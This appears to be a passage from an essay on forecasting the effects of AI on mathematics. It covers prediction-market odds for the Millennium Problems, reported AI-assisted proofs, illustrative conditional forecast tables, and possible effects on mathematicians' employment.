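Some people saw this in advance. A trader commented on *Will at least 4 of the 7 Millennium Problems be solved*, a prediction market about 2040. The trader noted that this market put the chance of at least four solutions at 50%, while another put the chance of at least two at 70%. The Poincaré conjecture already counted as one, so the prices implied a 71% chance of at least three more solutions if there was at least one more. If the six remaining problems had been independent and equally hard, that chance would have been only about 11%. The traders evidently thought that whatever solved one problem would probably solve several.

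The 33-year error in the median date for the Riemann hypothesis should therefore not count as a second failure of the same size. But it suggests that people who forecast each problem from its own history gave too little thought to what the problems would have in common.

### Writing forecasts for what is still open

Many of the consequences for mathematics are still uncertain. For instance, there is no readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians' use of AI is also changing. The main ideas in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) were developed without AI by February 2026, and AI was then used to prove seven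 of the technical results in the final version.

Forecasters now have a better reference class for what AI can prove. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly nine families per hundred problems. However, OpenAI chose the problems, and newer models should do better.

The conditional forecasts below each have a condition that somebody can check before the outcome is known. The probabilities are only illustrations.

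| Condition | Outcome | If met | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a qualifying journal publishes a full solution of Navier–Stokes or Riemann that relied on AI | The Clay Institute declares that problem solved by the end of 2030 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| By the end of 2027, someone releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis under a million lines long | A journal accepts a written proof of under 1,000 pages by the end of 2029 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
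| By the end of 2027, someone proves the Yang–Mills mass gap | By the end of 2029, someone settles P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the 0.01 allows for a change in the Clay Institute's rules, without which the outcome would be impossible if the condition fails. If the condition has a probability of 0.85, the unconditional forecast is 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.30. Even with the proofs in hand, the panel's 2030 question might have only a 30% chance of resolving "yes", not far above the 20% of August 2025. The third row reflects how closely the forecaster thinks the remaining problems are linked, and its result will be evidence of how closely they are.

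Employment is harder to forecast. The panel's closest forecast is about the largest technology companies, where the median expert expects the share of new hires with at most a year's experience to stay near its current low level. We can infer little from it about mathematicians, most of whom work at universities and spend much of their time teaching, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't reduce the number of students who need to learn calculus.

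A usable condition might be that at least half of a random sample of 200 mathematics research papers from 2028 disclose that AI proved one of their results. The outcome could be the change between 2026 and 2031 in mathematics teachers' share of all US university teachers, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Using a share instead of a count removes some of the effect of student numbers and university budgets, which could easily hide any effect of AI.

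| Change in mathematics teachers' share | If at least half disclose | If fewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by at least 10% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Changes by less than 10% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Rises by at least 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The Bureau changes or drops the measure | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The forecaster expects heavy use of AI to make a large change in mathematicians' employment more likely in both directions, because universities might hire fewer of them, or hire more to explain what AI has proved. A separate forecast for new research posts would be useful, since those could disappear long before teaching jobs do.

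Once everybody uses AI, researchers may stop mentioning it, which would make the condition less reliable. Some of the panel's forecasters noticed this problem in a similar question about other sciences. To avoid it, the forecaster can ask the people who wrote the 200 papers directly whether they used AI, and should add this step to the condition now, while nobody knows which answer it would favour.
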